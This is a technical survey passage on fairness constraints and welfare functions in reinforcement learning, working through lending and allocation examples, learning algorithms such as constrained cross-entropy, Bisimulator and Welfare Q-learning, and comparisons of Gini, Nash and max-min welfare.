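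Adding the starting group to the state could fix this, but the policy could then treat two people of the same age with the same record differently because one of them first applied at 39. To prevent this, the program would have to include a constraint that the ratio $\lambda(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')$ be the same for both, and an equality between ratios is generally not linear. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* uses a constraint of this form to keep its policy from depending on one part of the state.

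The same difficulty arises for a lender that is not allowed to consider group membership. Since the group is part of the state, the linear program allows different decisions about otherwise identical applicants. Some later work deliberately permits this. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each group its own policy and limits the gap between the groups' returns on each of several tasks.

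### Existence, randomness and the Bellman equation

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, which we can find one state at a time using the Bellman equation. A parity constraint links the states, because how much one group may receive depends on what the other group gets. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that constraints invalidate the Bellman optimality equations, so working backwards from the last round no longer gives the optimal policy.

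Wen and colleagues prove with a small example that the best fair policy may have to randomize. Majority applicants receive an average benefit of ½ whatever the decision-maker does. Minority applicants receive 0 or 1, depending on the first decision about them. If the allowed gap between the groups' averages is below ½, neither decision is fair when applied to everyone, but deciding by coin toss gives both groups an average of ½.

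A change to the same example shows that a fair policy may not exist. If minority applicants receive 0 after either decision, the gap is always ½, so the linear program has no solution. This is most likely to matter where one group's disadvantage comes from circumstances the decision-maker cannot influence.

A fair policy always exists if the benefit depends only on the action, as when $w$ counts loan offers. The decision-maker can choose actions with the same probabilities in every state, for example by approving everyone or tossing a coin for each applicant. Both groups then receive the same average benefit, however different their members are. The theorem does not limit how much reward the decision-maker loses by using such a policy.

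### Two groups and two ways to measure benefit

In this example, a lender decides once per applicant whether to lend, and the applicants form two groups of equal size. Applicants in group A repay with probability 0.8 and those in group B with probability 0.6. The lender earns 3 from a repaid loan, 0 from a default and 2 from a refusal. A loan to someone in group A therefore earns 2.4 on average, which is 0.4 more than a refusal. A loan to someone in group B earns 1.8 on average, which is 0.2 less than a refusal.

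If the lender approves a share $a$ of group A and a share $b$ of group B, it earns $2 + 0.2a - 0.1b$ per applicant. Without a constraint, it approves all of group A and none of group B, and earns 2.2. If benefit means receiving a loan, parity requires $a = b$. The lender then earns $2 + 0.1a$, so it approves everyone and earns 2.1.

Now suppose an applicant's benefit is 2 for repaying a loan, −1 for defaulting and 0 for being refused. The average benefit of a loan is then 1.4 for applicants in group A and 0.8 for those in group B. Parity requires $1.4a = 0.8b$, so the lender must approve 4/7 as large a share of group A as of group B. Its earnings, $2 + b/70$, are highest when it approves all of group B and 4/7 of group A. All benefits in the table use this second scale.

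| Requirement | Group A approved | Group B approved | Lender earns | Benefit, group A | Benefit, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | none | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Equal approval rates | all | all | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Equal expected benefit | 4/7 | all | 2.014 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Refusing everyone is the only deterministic policy that equalizes expected benefit, and it earns 2. The best fair policy earns more by mixing two deterministic policies. It approves everyone with probability 4/7 and otherwise approves only group B. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that, for long-run average costs, such a mixture needs at most one more deterministic policy than there are independent binding constraints. The same geometric argument works with discounting, so a single parity constraint requires at most two deterministic policies.

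The example also shows where the Bellman equation falls short. Suppose a regulator charged the lender 2/7 for every unit of benefit it gave to group A and paid it 2/7 for every unit it gave to group B. A loan to group A would then be worth the same as a refusal, and a loan to group B would be worth about 0.03 more than a refusal. With these adjusted rewards, comparing the actions state by state gives the right answer for group B but a tie for group A, where only the parity constraint determines that the share should be 4/7.

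### Who gains and who loses

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) criticizes group fairness metrics in general for comparing decisions rather than their consequences, and counting loans as benefits is open to the same criticism. The second benefit function corrects this but gives a worse result than equal approval rates. Group A loses 0.6 per applicant, the lender loses about 0.09, and group B gains nothing.

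The lender can achieve parity by making one group better off or the other worse off, and it chooses whichever is cheaper. Small changes in the numbers can make it refuse everyone. If the applicant's loss from a default is 1.5 instead of 1, applicants still gain from a loan on average, by 1.3 in group A and 0.6 in group B. But if the lender approved all of group B, parity would let it approve only 46% of group A, and it would earn less than the 2 it gets by refusing everyone. The lender does better by refusing everyone once the applicant's loss from a default exceeds 4/3.

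The best policy under the constraint also depends on the mix of applicants. With the original loss of 1, the lender refuses everyone if group A makes up less than 7/15 of applicants, or about 47%. In an unconstrained MDP, a policy that is best from every state remains best whatever the mix. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* studies this dependence in constrained MDPs.

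Even when both groups must receive the same average number of loans, the disadvantaged group may gain nothing. In the two-round example from the first section, the lender's best policy gives prime applicants two loans and subprime applicants one, which averages 5/3 loans for the majority and 4/3 for the minority. Giving a subprime minority applicant an additional first-round loan costs the lender 0.2, while refusing a subprime majority applicant in the second round costs 0.1. If the groups are the same size, one of the cheapest fair policies is to refuse all second-round loans to subprime majority applicants. This lowers the majority's average to 4/3 and leaves the minority's loans unchanged.

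Requiring a minimum benefit for every group avoids this problem. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) takes this approach. In one of its tests, the most rewarding policy without a fairness requirement stays with one group indefinitely and earns at most 0.3 per step on average. With the requirement, the paper's algorithm soon gives every group at least 0.04. Raising the minimum reduces the total reward, and at the highest minimums all groups receive the same amount. In the illustration with groups A and B, a minimum of 0.8 for each group would lead the lender to approve everyone. Group B would get as much as it does under equal expected benefit, and both group A and the lender would get more.

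Wen and colleagues' method could handle a minimum, since they note that it also works with one-sided inequalities. Someone would still have to choose the minimum, and groups' outcomes could differ by any amount above it.

### Whether the counterfactual criticism applies

Blandin and Kash's criticism of Wen and colleagues concerns who counts as qualified. Demographic parity has no qualified set, so a lender cannot improve its result by making some applicants look unqualified. Blandin and Kash's generalization in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021), the preprint of their paper, includes a version of demographic parity that also has no qualified set.

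Demographic parity compares only the benefits that people receive under the policy being judged, so a policy can satisfy it even if another policy would have been much better for them. In Wen and colleagues' loan model, a bank that refuses everyone forever has zero gap between the groups' average benefits, even though each refusal makes the applicant look less able to repay.

The linear program already covers every policy, including the one that approves everyone in groups A and B, so more information about other policies would not solve this problem. The program rules out approving everyone because the benefits are unequal, although nobody would be worse off than under the policy it selects. Choosing to approve everyone would require a definition based on comparing what each person receives with what that person could have received.

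The narrower comparison does make auditing easier. An auditor who has agreed on a benefit function can check demographic parity from records of what happened to applicants under the current policy, without estimating whether those the lender refused would have repaid.

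## Learning a fair policy when the dynamics are unknown

Solving the linear program for demographic parity requires knowing how each loan or refusal changes an applicant's circumstances. In practice a lender has to learn this from experience, and a fairness constraint makes the learning harder.

The lender could search through policies directly without using the transition probabilities, for example by adjusting the parameters of a neural network. But the problem is not convex without occupancy measures, so a search that makes small improvements can stop at a fair policy far from the best one.

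Noisy estimates are another difficulty. Suppose a policy's true gap between groups is 0.12, the limit is 0.10 and the lender's estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The policy passes the test about a quarter of the time. Unfair policies are often more profitable, so a search that tries hundreds of policies and keeps the most profitable ones that pass will tend to select policies that passed by luck.

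The lender also has to try actions to learn their effects, and may treat people unfairly before it knows enough to avoid doing so.

### Searching over policies by simulation

Wen and colleagues use a constrained version of the cross-entropy method, a general search technique. It keeps a probability distribution over policy parameters $\theta$ and repeatedly moves it towards parameters that did well. Each iteration has five steps:

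1. Draw $n$ policies from the current distribution.
2. Simulate each policy on $m$ applicants, and estimate the lender's return and the gap between the groups' average benefits.
3. Count the policies whose estimated gap is at most $(1-\sigma)\epsilon$, which is slightly stricter than the real limit $\epsilon$.
4. If at least $n'$ policies pass, keep the $n'$ of them with the highest returns. Otherwise, keep the $n'$ policies with the smallest gaps, whatever their returns.
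5. Move the distribution part of the way towards the policies kept, giving more weight to those with higher returns.

The search therefore looks for fairness first and considers profit only when enough policies are fair. The update in step 5 is

$$\hat\eta \leftarrow \alpha\,\frac{\sum_i \hat R_i\,\Gamma(\theta_i)}{\sum_i \hat R_i} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\eta,$$

where $\hat R_i$ is the estimated return of policy $i$ and $\alpha$ is the size of the move. $\hat\eta$ holds the averages that define the distribution. For a bell curve these are the averages of $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, and $\Gamma(\theta)$ is that pair of numbers.

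The stricter limit in step 3 makes it less likely that a policy passes because of a lucky estimate. If the number of simulated applicants is proportional to $1/(\sigma\epsilon)^2$, and each simulation is long enough, a policy that passes is within the real limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $1/(\sigma\epsilon)^2$ is 10,000. The probability applies to each policy separately, so a search that tests thousands of policies needs a small $\delta$. This adds little computation because the number of simulations grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. The search is not guaranteed to find the best fair policy.

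In the loan simulation, the bank's most profitable policy had an equal-opportunity gap of 0.37. The search reduced it to 0.10 while the bank's return stayed at 10.43. But the method needs a simulator. Without one, each iteration would subject $n \times m$ real applicants to policies that often break the constraint.

### Staying fair while learning

Wen and colleagues also propose a method for learning on real applicants, which they call naive. The lender begins with a conservative policy that is fair whatever the transition probabilities are, such as tossing a coin for every applicant if benefit means receiving a loan. After $N_0$ applicants, the lender estimates the transition probabilities by counting, calculates the best policy with a gap of at most $\epsilon/2$ under those estimates, and uses it from then on. With high probability the true gap is at most $\epsilon$ if

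$$N_0 = \frac{128\,T^2\,|S|^2\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(2|S|^2|A|/\delta)}{\lambda_0^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest share of time that the conservative policy spends on any state-action pair. For the two-round lending example with groups of equal size, coin tosses, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives roughly 100 billion applicants. A real lender would need far fewer, because the bound allows for the worst possible dynamics.

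Over $N$ applicants, the lender's total loss compared with a fair policy that it could have calculated in advance grows as $N^{2/3}$. That comparison policy has to meet a stricter limit of $\epsilon/4$. The result also requires $\epsilon$ to shrink as $N$ grows, apparently in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$. (The paper prints $N^{-2/3}$, which would require more exploration than there are applicants.)

Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, update the policy after every applicant instead of once. They also allow groups to have different dynamics. In their lending example, a refusal can lower the credit scores of the disadvantaged group but not those of the other group. Their constraint is demographic parity in total benefit, with tolerance $\epsilon$, and the lender must start with a known policy $\pi_0$ whose gap is smaller than that. For each new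 applicant, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities from everything observed so far, and works out how uncertain each estimate is.
2. For each pair of groups $i$ and $j$, it calculates an optimistic benefit $W^{+}_i(\pi)$ for one and a pessimistic benefit $W^{-}_j(\pi)$ for the other. A policy is admissible only if $W^{+}_i(\pi) - W^{-}_j(\pi) \le \epsilon$, whichever group gets the optimistic estimate.
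3. If the estimates are so uncertain that even $\pi_0$ comes too close to the limit, it uses $\pi_0$ and gathers more data.
4. Otherwise, it uses a linear program to find the admissible policy with the highest optimistic return for the lender.

Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.20 loans per person and the estimated averages are 1.50 and 1.45 loans, each uncertain by 0.10. The gap could be as large as 1.60 − 1.35 = 0.25, so the policy is inadmissible. Once more data reduces the uncertainty to 0.05, the largest possible gap is 0.15 and the lender may use the policy.

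Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never uses an unfair policy. The lender's total loss is a fixed amount for the time spent on $\pi_0$, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of applicants. For a million applicants, the square root is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for a bound that grows with $N^{2/3}$, although both bounds also have large constants. To allow for uncertainty, the algorithm multiplies the basic margin of error by a large factor, which is 101 with two groups, ten credit scores and five rounds.

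In their lending experiment, Satija and colleagues compared their algorithm with a learner that treats its current estimates as exact. That learner lost very little return but broke the constraint many times. Their algorithm almost never broke it, whether the advantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. They acknowledge that requiring a fair starting policy is a strong assumption. In this experiment, $\pi_0$ approves everyone, which is fair if benefit means receiving a loan but may be expensive for the bank.

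### Fairness at every step

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* applies its requirement of parity in each round $h$ either to approval rates among all applicants or to approval rates among those who are qualified at that point. (A policy can influence who is qualified, which creates a loophole in the second version.) In the demographic parity version, the lender in episode $k$ maximizes its estimated return subject to

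$$\big|\hat P_k(a_h = 1 \mid \text{group } 0) - \hat P_k(a_h = 1 \mid \text{group } 1)\big| \le \hat c_{k,h} \quad \text{for every } h.$$

The permitted gap $\hat c_{k,h}$ is wide at first and narrows as data accumulates. If it were zero from the start, estimation errors could rule out the best policy that is actually fair.

To keep learning, the lender adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried. In episode $k$, it must also approve applicants at every credit score with a probability of at least $k^{-1/3}$, which is 10% at episode 1,000 and 1% at episode one million. The lender therefore continues to observe the results of lending to people it would otherwise always refuse.

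Both the lender's loss and the unfairness shrink in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$, so halving either takes about eight times as many episodes. Unlike Satija and colleagues' guarantee, this one allows fairness violations during learning. It also assumes that any state can follow any other in a single step. A borrower with the lowest credit score would need some chance of having the highest one in the next round. The two-round lending example would not meet this assumption, because an applicant's type never changes.

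Calculating the policy is also harder than before. The lender can use an applicant's score but not whether the applicant is qualified, and this restriction makes the constraints quadratic. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. In the experiment, which used credit data with five score levels and eight rounds, a commercial solver ran for up to 300 seconds on each problem. For a given return, the method had smaller gaps than a baseline that subtracts a penalty for unfairness from the return.

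### Steering a whole population

The state can describe a population instead of a person. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the joint distribution of features, qualifications and group membership, and an action as a complete decision rule, such as a minimum score for each group. Each step has a loss and a measure of disparity $D$, both between 0 and 1. The learner minimizes total loss while keeping the total of $1-D$ over $H$ steps above a threshold $\tilde c$.

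A learner could choose $D$ to measure the gap between groups in approval rates or in the share of people who are qualified. A lender can influence the second gap only through the effects of its decisions on people, so a one-shot classifier cannot pursue the goal of reducing it.

Yin and colleagues' algorithm, L-UCBFair, puts a price $\nu$ on fairness. In each episode, it estimates one $Q$ function for reward and another for fairness, with a bonus for options it knows little about. It then favours decision rules with a high value of $Q_r + \nu Q_g$. After calculating the expected fairness $V_g^k$ of its policy for the episode, it updates the price:

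$$\nu_{k+1} = \min\big\{\max\{\nu_k + \eta\,(\tilde c - V_g^k),\; 0\},\; \nu_{\max}\big\}.$$

The weight on fairness increases for the next policy if the current policy falls short of the fairness threshold, and decreases if it exceeds the threshold.

The total loss of reward and the total shortfall in fairness over $K$ episodes both grow no faster than $\sqrt K$, so the average per episode tends to zero. But the shortfall is summed over episodes, so an episode that is fairer than required can cancel out an unfair one. The proof also requires rewards and transitions to be linear in known features. Yin and colleagues say that real problems often violate such assumptions, and they test a second algorithm, R-TD3, that has no guarantee. It minimizes a mixture of loss and disparity, with the weight on disparity rising steadily from almost zero at the first step to 100% at the last.

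They simulated populations based on a standard census dataset, over episodes of 150 steps. The aim was to accept as many qualified people as possible while keeping the two groups' approval rates similar. Rules that considered only the current step drove the groups' qualification rates apart. This happened even when the rules included a penalty for unequal approval rates, and with that penalty the violations grew over time. Both reinforcement learning algorithms led the two groups towards high qualification rates. In another simulation, where approving more people reduced later qualification rates, L-UCBFair accepted fewer qualified people at first and more later.

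Some people are therefore worse off early on so that the policy can improve later. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, criticize online learning for this and for two practical reasons. First, the results of a decision can take years to appear. Common datasets record reoffending after two years, and a loan can run for 30. Second, each time the lender updates its policy, applicants may receive different decisions from earlier applicants with identical files.

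They propose learning the dynamics from historical data and then deploying a single policy. If $P^z_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities for group $z$ under policy $\pi$, and $\mu^z$ is the group's distribution of credit scores, the policy must satisfy

$$\mu^z = \mu^z P^z_\pi \quad \text{for every group } z,$$

with distributions $\mu^z$ that meet the chosen definition of fairness. Once there, the population stays there. To make sure it arrives, they also require that people can eventually move from any score to any other, and that scores do not return in fixed cycles. The population then converges to the fair distribution from any starting point. This only works if the historical data is good enough to estimate the dynamics and if the dynamics don't change. The population may also be treated unfairly on the way, although Rateike and colleagues show that subsidies could prevent this.

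### Making two groups look alike to the learner

When there are too many states to count visits to each, a neural network has to generalize between them. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021) study recommendation systems with this many states in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*. They require return parity, meaning that the expected returns from two groups differ by at most $\epsilon$. In these systems the user's rating is both the decision-maker's reward and the measure of the person's benefit. In lending, the reward and the benefit can differ, and Blandin and Kash (2024) criticize measuring fairness by the decision-maker's reward alone in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*.

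Chi and colleagues prove that the gap in returns is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r_0 - r_1\rVert_\infty + R\,D_\pi + d(\mu^{\pi_0}, \mu^{\pi_1})\Big).$$

The first term is the largest difference between the two groups' rewards for the same state and action. $D_\pi$ measures how differently the policy treats the groups in the same state, and $R$ is the largest possible reward. The last term is the distance between the distributions of states that the groups visit. If rewards and treatment are the same for both groups, only this last term remains.

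Their algorithm tries to reduce it. It trains a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates $Q^{*}$, with a separate component for each group that translates states into features. It alternates between improving the estimates and making the two groups' features more alike. In the second phase, it changes only the component for the group with the higher return, to limit harm to the other group.

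The theorem doesn't fully cover this method, because it is about people's states, while the algorithm aligns the network's descriptions of those states. Two users can have the same description and still be in different situations, so similar descriptions don't guarantee similar returns. The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental. Chi and colleagues simulated sequences of 32 recommendations using film and book ratings. More frequent alignment reduced the gap between men and women and between younger and older users, but it also reduced the overall return.

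*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (December 2024) changes the problem that the learner sees. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave under a policy, by adding the difference in immediate reward to the discounted distance between the states that follow:

$$d(x,y) = \big|R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)\big| + \gamma\, W_1(d)\big(\tau^\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \tau^\pi(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

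Here $x$ and $y$ each combine a state with a group, $\tau^\pi$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $W_1(d)$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance $d(x,y)$ is never smaller than the difference in expected return, so two people at distance zero have equal expected returns.

The paper's algorithm, the Bisimulator, repeats three steps. It first learns a correction to the reward that reduces the difference between people of the same rank in their respective groups, for example the median applicant in each. It can then adjust the observed changes in people's circumstances, for example by adding more points to a disadvantaged borrower's displayed credit score after a repayment. Finally, it trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the modified problem, with no fairness constraint.

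The theorem applies to whatever rewards the metric uses, which in this algorithm are the corrected rewards. Equal corrected returns don't imply equal original returns, so the proof alone doesn't establish fairness in the original problem. The paper also notes that convergence is still an open question for methods of this kind.

### Results on shared tests

The Bisimulator paper compares several methods on a lending simulation and a college admissions simulation, both extended from a 2020 benchmark. Each lending episode has 10,000 decisions, and each admissions episode has 1,000. In the table, recall is the decision-maker's acceptance rate among people who would repay or graduate, and the credit gap is the distance between the groups' score distributions at the end. PPO is a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

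| Method | Lending: return | Lending: credit gap | Lending: recall gap | Admissions: return | Admissions: recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no fairness | 3,869 | 3.02 | 0.54 | 194 | 0.78 |
| Bisimulator with PPO | 3,583 | 2.24 | 0.00 | 192 | 0.00 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 2.28 | 0.02 | 202 | 0.08 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3,440 | 2.52 | 0.25 | 152 | 0.34 |
| Advantage-regularized PPO | 3,366 | 2.31 | 0.06 | 172 | 0.14 |

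The Bisimulator and ELBERT-PO, a 2024 method that limits differences in the rate at which groups benefit, performed best, with neither clearly ahead. The Bisimulator had the smaller recall gap in admissions, and the differences in return are within the margins of error. In lending, the Bisimulator reduced the bank's return by about 7% and the credit gap by about a quarter. Correcting the reward alone worked just as well, so changing the learner's observations added little in these tests.

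Lagrangian PPO, one of Satija and colleagues' methods for large problems, adds an adjustable penalty for unequal returns. Its recall gaps are large partly because it is designed to equalize returns rather than recall.

In a harder version of the lending test, repayment also depends on a borrower's conscientiousness, which the bank can't see. PPO without a fairness requirement earned a return of 2,013, slightly less than the Bisimulator's 2,116 and ELBERT-PO's 2,111. A fairness requirement can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO probably hadn't found the best policy.

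The Bisimulator's recall was 1.00 in both groups, but recall is a limited measure of success. It doesn't count loans to people who default, so a bank that approves everyone also has a recall of 1.00. The returns show that the policies remained profitable, but not how many borrowers ended up worse off.

Two papers from 2025 extend the range of problems. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* handles very large numbers of overlapping groups, and its guarantees hold even when there are too many states to list. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* is meant for cases such as a recommendation system that gets equal click rates from two groups while one gradually leaves the platform.

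### Equal actions, equal states and equal returns

These methods make different things equal, and each requirement can be met at the expense of the better-off group.

| Method | What it makes equal | How the better-off group could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained cross-entropy; Satija and colleagues | Benefit over all rounds | More refusals in any round |
| Stepwise constraints | Approval rates in each round | More refusals in every round |
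| Yin and colleagues, with qualification rates; Rateike and colleagues | The condition of the population | Falling qualifications or credit scores |
| Chi and colleagues | Return from each group | Worse recommendations |
| Bisimulator | Corrected rewards and what follows them | A lower reward for serving that group well |

An example with two groups shows how much the requirements can differ. Groups A and B start with the same average credit score, but group A repays 80% of its loans and group B repays 60%. As in Liu and colleagues' simulation, a repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. A loan therefore raises a group A borrower's score by 30 points on average and lowers a group B borrower's by 15.

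If the lender approves everyone, the two groups have equal approval rates and numbers of loans, but their average scores end up 45 points apart. If the lender can't tell members of the same group apart, the only way to keep the average scores equal after one round is to refuse everyone. Group A then misses a 30-point gain and group B avoids a 15-point loss.

Satija and colleagues give an example in which the worse-off group gains nothing. Two groups of agents cross a grid to reach a goal, one moving reliably and the other often slipping off course. The fair policy sends the reliable group on a longer route so that both take about the same time. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to help the slower group.

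As with the linear program, the constraints themselves do not prevent levelling down, but it does not always happen. In the first lending test, the Bisimulator raised recall from PPO's 0.42 to 1.00 in the disadvantaged group and from 0.95 to 1.00 in the other group.

The 2024 paper by Blandin and Kash replaces the constraint with a weighted sum of the decision-maker's return, the groups' qualifications and the difference between them. Because raising qualifications is itself a goal, suitable weights guarantee that the policy respects a "no-harm" principle.

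## Sharing rewards fairly among several people

Two groups that do equally badly satisfy a parity constraint. The welfare-function approach avoids this by scoring outcomes instead of requiring equality. Each person or group $i$ has a separate return $J_i(\pi)$, and the decision-maker looks for the policy with the highest overall score:

$$\max_\pi \; W\big(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi)\big).$$

Weng (2019) proposed this for deep reinforcement learning in another paper called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. He tested it on a simulated junction with eight lanes of traffic. The fairer controller spread the waiting much more evenly across the lanes than a controller that minimized the average wait, and its average wait was only 1.5% longer, at 427.05 time steps instead of 420.72.

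The simplest choice of $W$ is the sum, but maximizing it can leave one person with little so that the others get more. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a delivery company whose program maximizes completed deliveries and neglects some locations. When the engineers increase the weight on those locations, the program starts neglecting others.

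### Three welfare functions

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, ask for three properties:

- **Efficiency:** if one policy gives somebody more and nobody less than another, it scores higher.
- **Impartiality:** swapping two people's returns doesn't change the score.
- **Equity:** moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one, by less than the gap between them, raises the score. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

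The plain sum lacks the third property, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. Researchers mostly use three alternatives. The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$, and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$G_w(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or its $n$-th root (the geometric mean). The max-min rule depends only on the lowest return. It is a limiting case of the Gini function, with all the weight on the worst-off person. With equal weights, the Gini function is the plain average.

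As an illustration, here are three possible pairs of returns for two people.

| Returns | Sum | Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Nash product | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 10 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| (4.5, 4.5) | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 4.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The sum is highest for (8, 2), and the other three measures are highest for (4.5, 4.5). A strict parity constraint would allow (2, 2) and forbid (8, 2). The Gini and Nash scores rank (2, 2) last, but the max-min rule ties it with (8, 2), so that rule lacks efficiency.

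Under Gini welfare, the equal split beats (8, 2) only if the worse-off person's weight, which somebody has to choose, is above 7/12. Nash welfare has no weights to choose, but if one person gets zero, the product is zero whatever the others get. Weng points out that breaking max-min ties by the next-lowest return still ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), which he calls debatable. The Nash product gives the same ranking.

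Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for Nash welfare from four axioms: efficiency, impartiality, a continuity condition, and a requirement that any comparison of two policies depend only on the ratio of each person's returns under the two. They prove that, when every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare and scores that rank policies the same way satisfy all four.

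The fourth axiom matters most in choosing between Nash welfare and the Gini score. If we measure the first person's returns in units a tenth as large, (8, 2) becomes (80, 2) and (4.5, 4.5) becomes (45, 4.5). The second pair still has the higher Nash product, but the Gini scores are now 28 and 18, which reverses their order. This favours Nash welfare if the units are arbitrary. If both people's returns are in the same meaningful unit, such as months in prison avoided, there is less reason to want a score that ignores the unit.

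Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives everyone at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the max-min policy. Their bound on the total loss while learning it over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps grows as $nH^{n+1}\sqrt{T}$, compared with $H^2\sqrt{T}$ for the other two functions. Much of that difference comes from scale, because a product of $n$ returns, each as large as $H$, can reach $H^n$. As a share of the largest possible score, the bounds differ only by a factor of $n$.

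### A coin toss between two unequal outcomes

Suppose a policy tosses a coin and gives two people returns of either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each person's expected return is 5, so the Nash product of the expected returns is 25. But the product is 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected product is 0. A policy that always gives (4.5, 4.5) scores 20.25 on both measures, so it ranks below the coin toss on the product of expected returns but above it on the expected product.

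Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare because they did not want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every episode. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) favor the welfare of expected returns, arguing that only this guarantees fair treatment.

Which is better seems to depend on whether the same people face the decision again. Luck evens out over a year of daily deliveries, but not in a single parole decision. Expected welfare also handles a single indivisible item awkwardly. Always giving it to the first person and tossing a coin for it both have an expected Nash product of 0, although most people would call the coin toss fairer.

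Earlier papers on bandit problems took the geometric mean of expected rewards. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) instead measures a learner's loss by the welfare of the rewards in the actual run.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

When the objective is a sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so a planner can ignore them. With a welfare function, they can change which option is best. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which two people have received (10, 0) and the last decision adds either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the other, the future rewards alone score 2 for the first option and 5 for the second. Over the whole episode, the first option leads to (10, 10), which scores 10, and the second leads to (15,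 5), which scores 7.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that when the objective is the welfare of expected returns, some optimal policy chooses actions based only on the current state, although it may have to randomize. The optimal policy can depend on the starting state, however. A policy that is best from the first state may no longer be best from a later one, so it cannot be found by working backwards.

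A policy may need memory to maximize expected welfare. In the two-person version of an example from Fan and colleagues, one person chosen at random receives a reward of 1, and the decision-maker then gives a reward of 1 to either person. A policy with memory can always give the second reward to the other person, reaching (1, 1), which has a geometric mean of 1. If the state doesn't record who received the first reward, a policy without memory gives both rewards to the same person half the time. The geometric mean is then 0, so the expected welfare is ½. With $n$ people, where the decision-maker can reward all but one, the expected welfare without memory falls to $1/n$.

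Researchers have responded with three kinds of method.

**Linear programming** suits the first reading. Each expected return is a weighted sum of the occupancy measure's entries, as in the program for demographic parity. For max-min, the program maximizes a number $t$ that may not exceed anyone's return. The Gini score is the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to people, which for ten people would mean 3.6 million constraints. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, need only $n^2$:

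$$\max \; \sum_i x_i + \sum_j y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + y_j \le w_i J_j \;\text{ for all } i, j,$$

together with the usual flow constraints. Nash welfare requires maximizing $\sum_i \log J_i$, which isn't linear but is concave, so standard convex optimization can find the best policy.

**Policy-gradient methods** handle problems with too many states to list. They adjust a neural network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases the score, which for the Gini function is

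$$\nabla_\theta\, G_w(J) = \sum_i w_{\text{rank}(i)}\, \nabla_\theta J_i.$$

The person who is currently worst off gets the largest weight, and the algorithm updates the ranking as it learns. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer also adapted DQN, but they note that their version maximizes expected welfare, which is a lower bound on the score they want.

**History-dependent methods** keep a running total $R$ of what each person has received. Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning stores a vector of estimated future returns for every state and action, and after $t$ steps takes the action that maximizes $W(R + \gamma^t Q(s,a))$. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy. Fan and colleagues prove that getting arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare is NP-hard even without randomness, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods among people.

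They also claim that the estimates always converge, but the proof seems to have a gap. It assumes that two similar tables of estimates stay similar after an update. If two actions have estimated returns of (2, 1) and (1, 2), a tiny change can switch the algorithm from one to the other, and the updated tables then differ by a lot.

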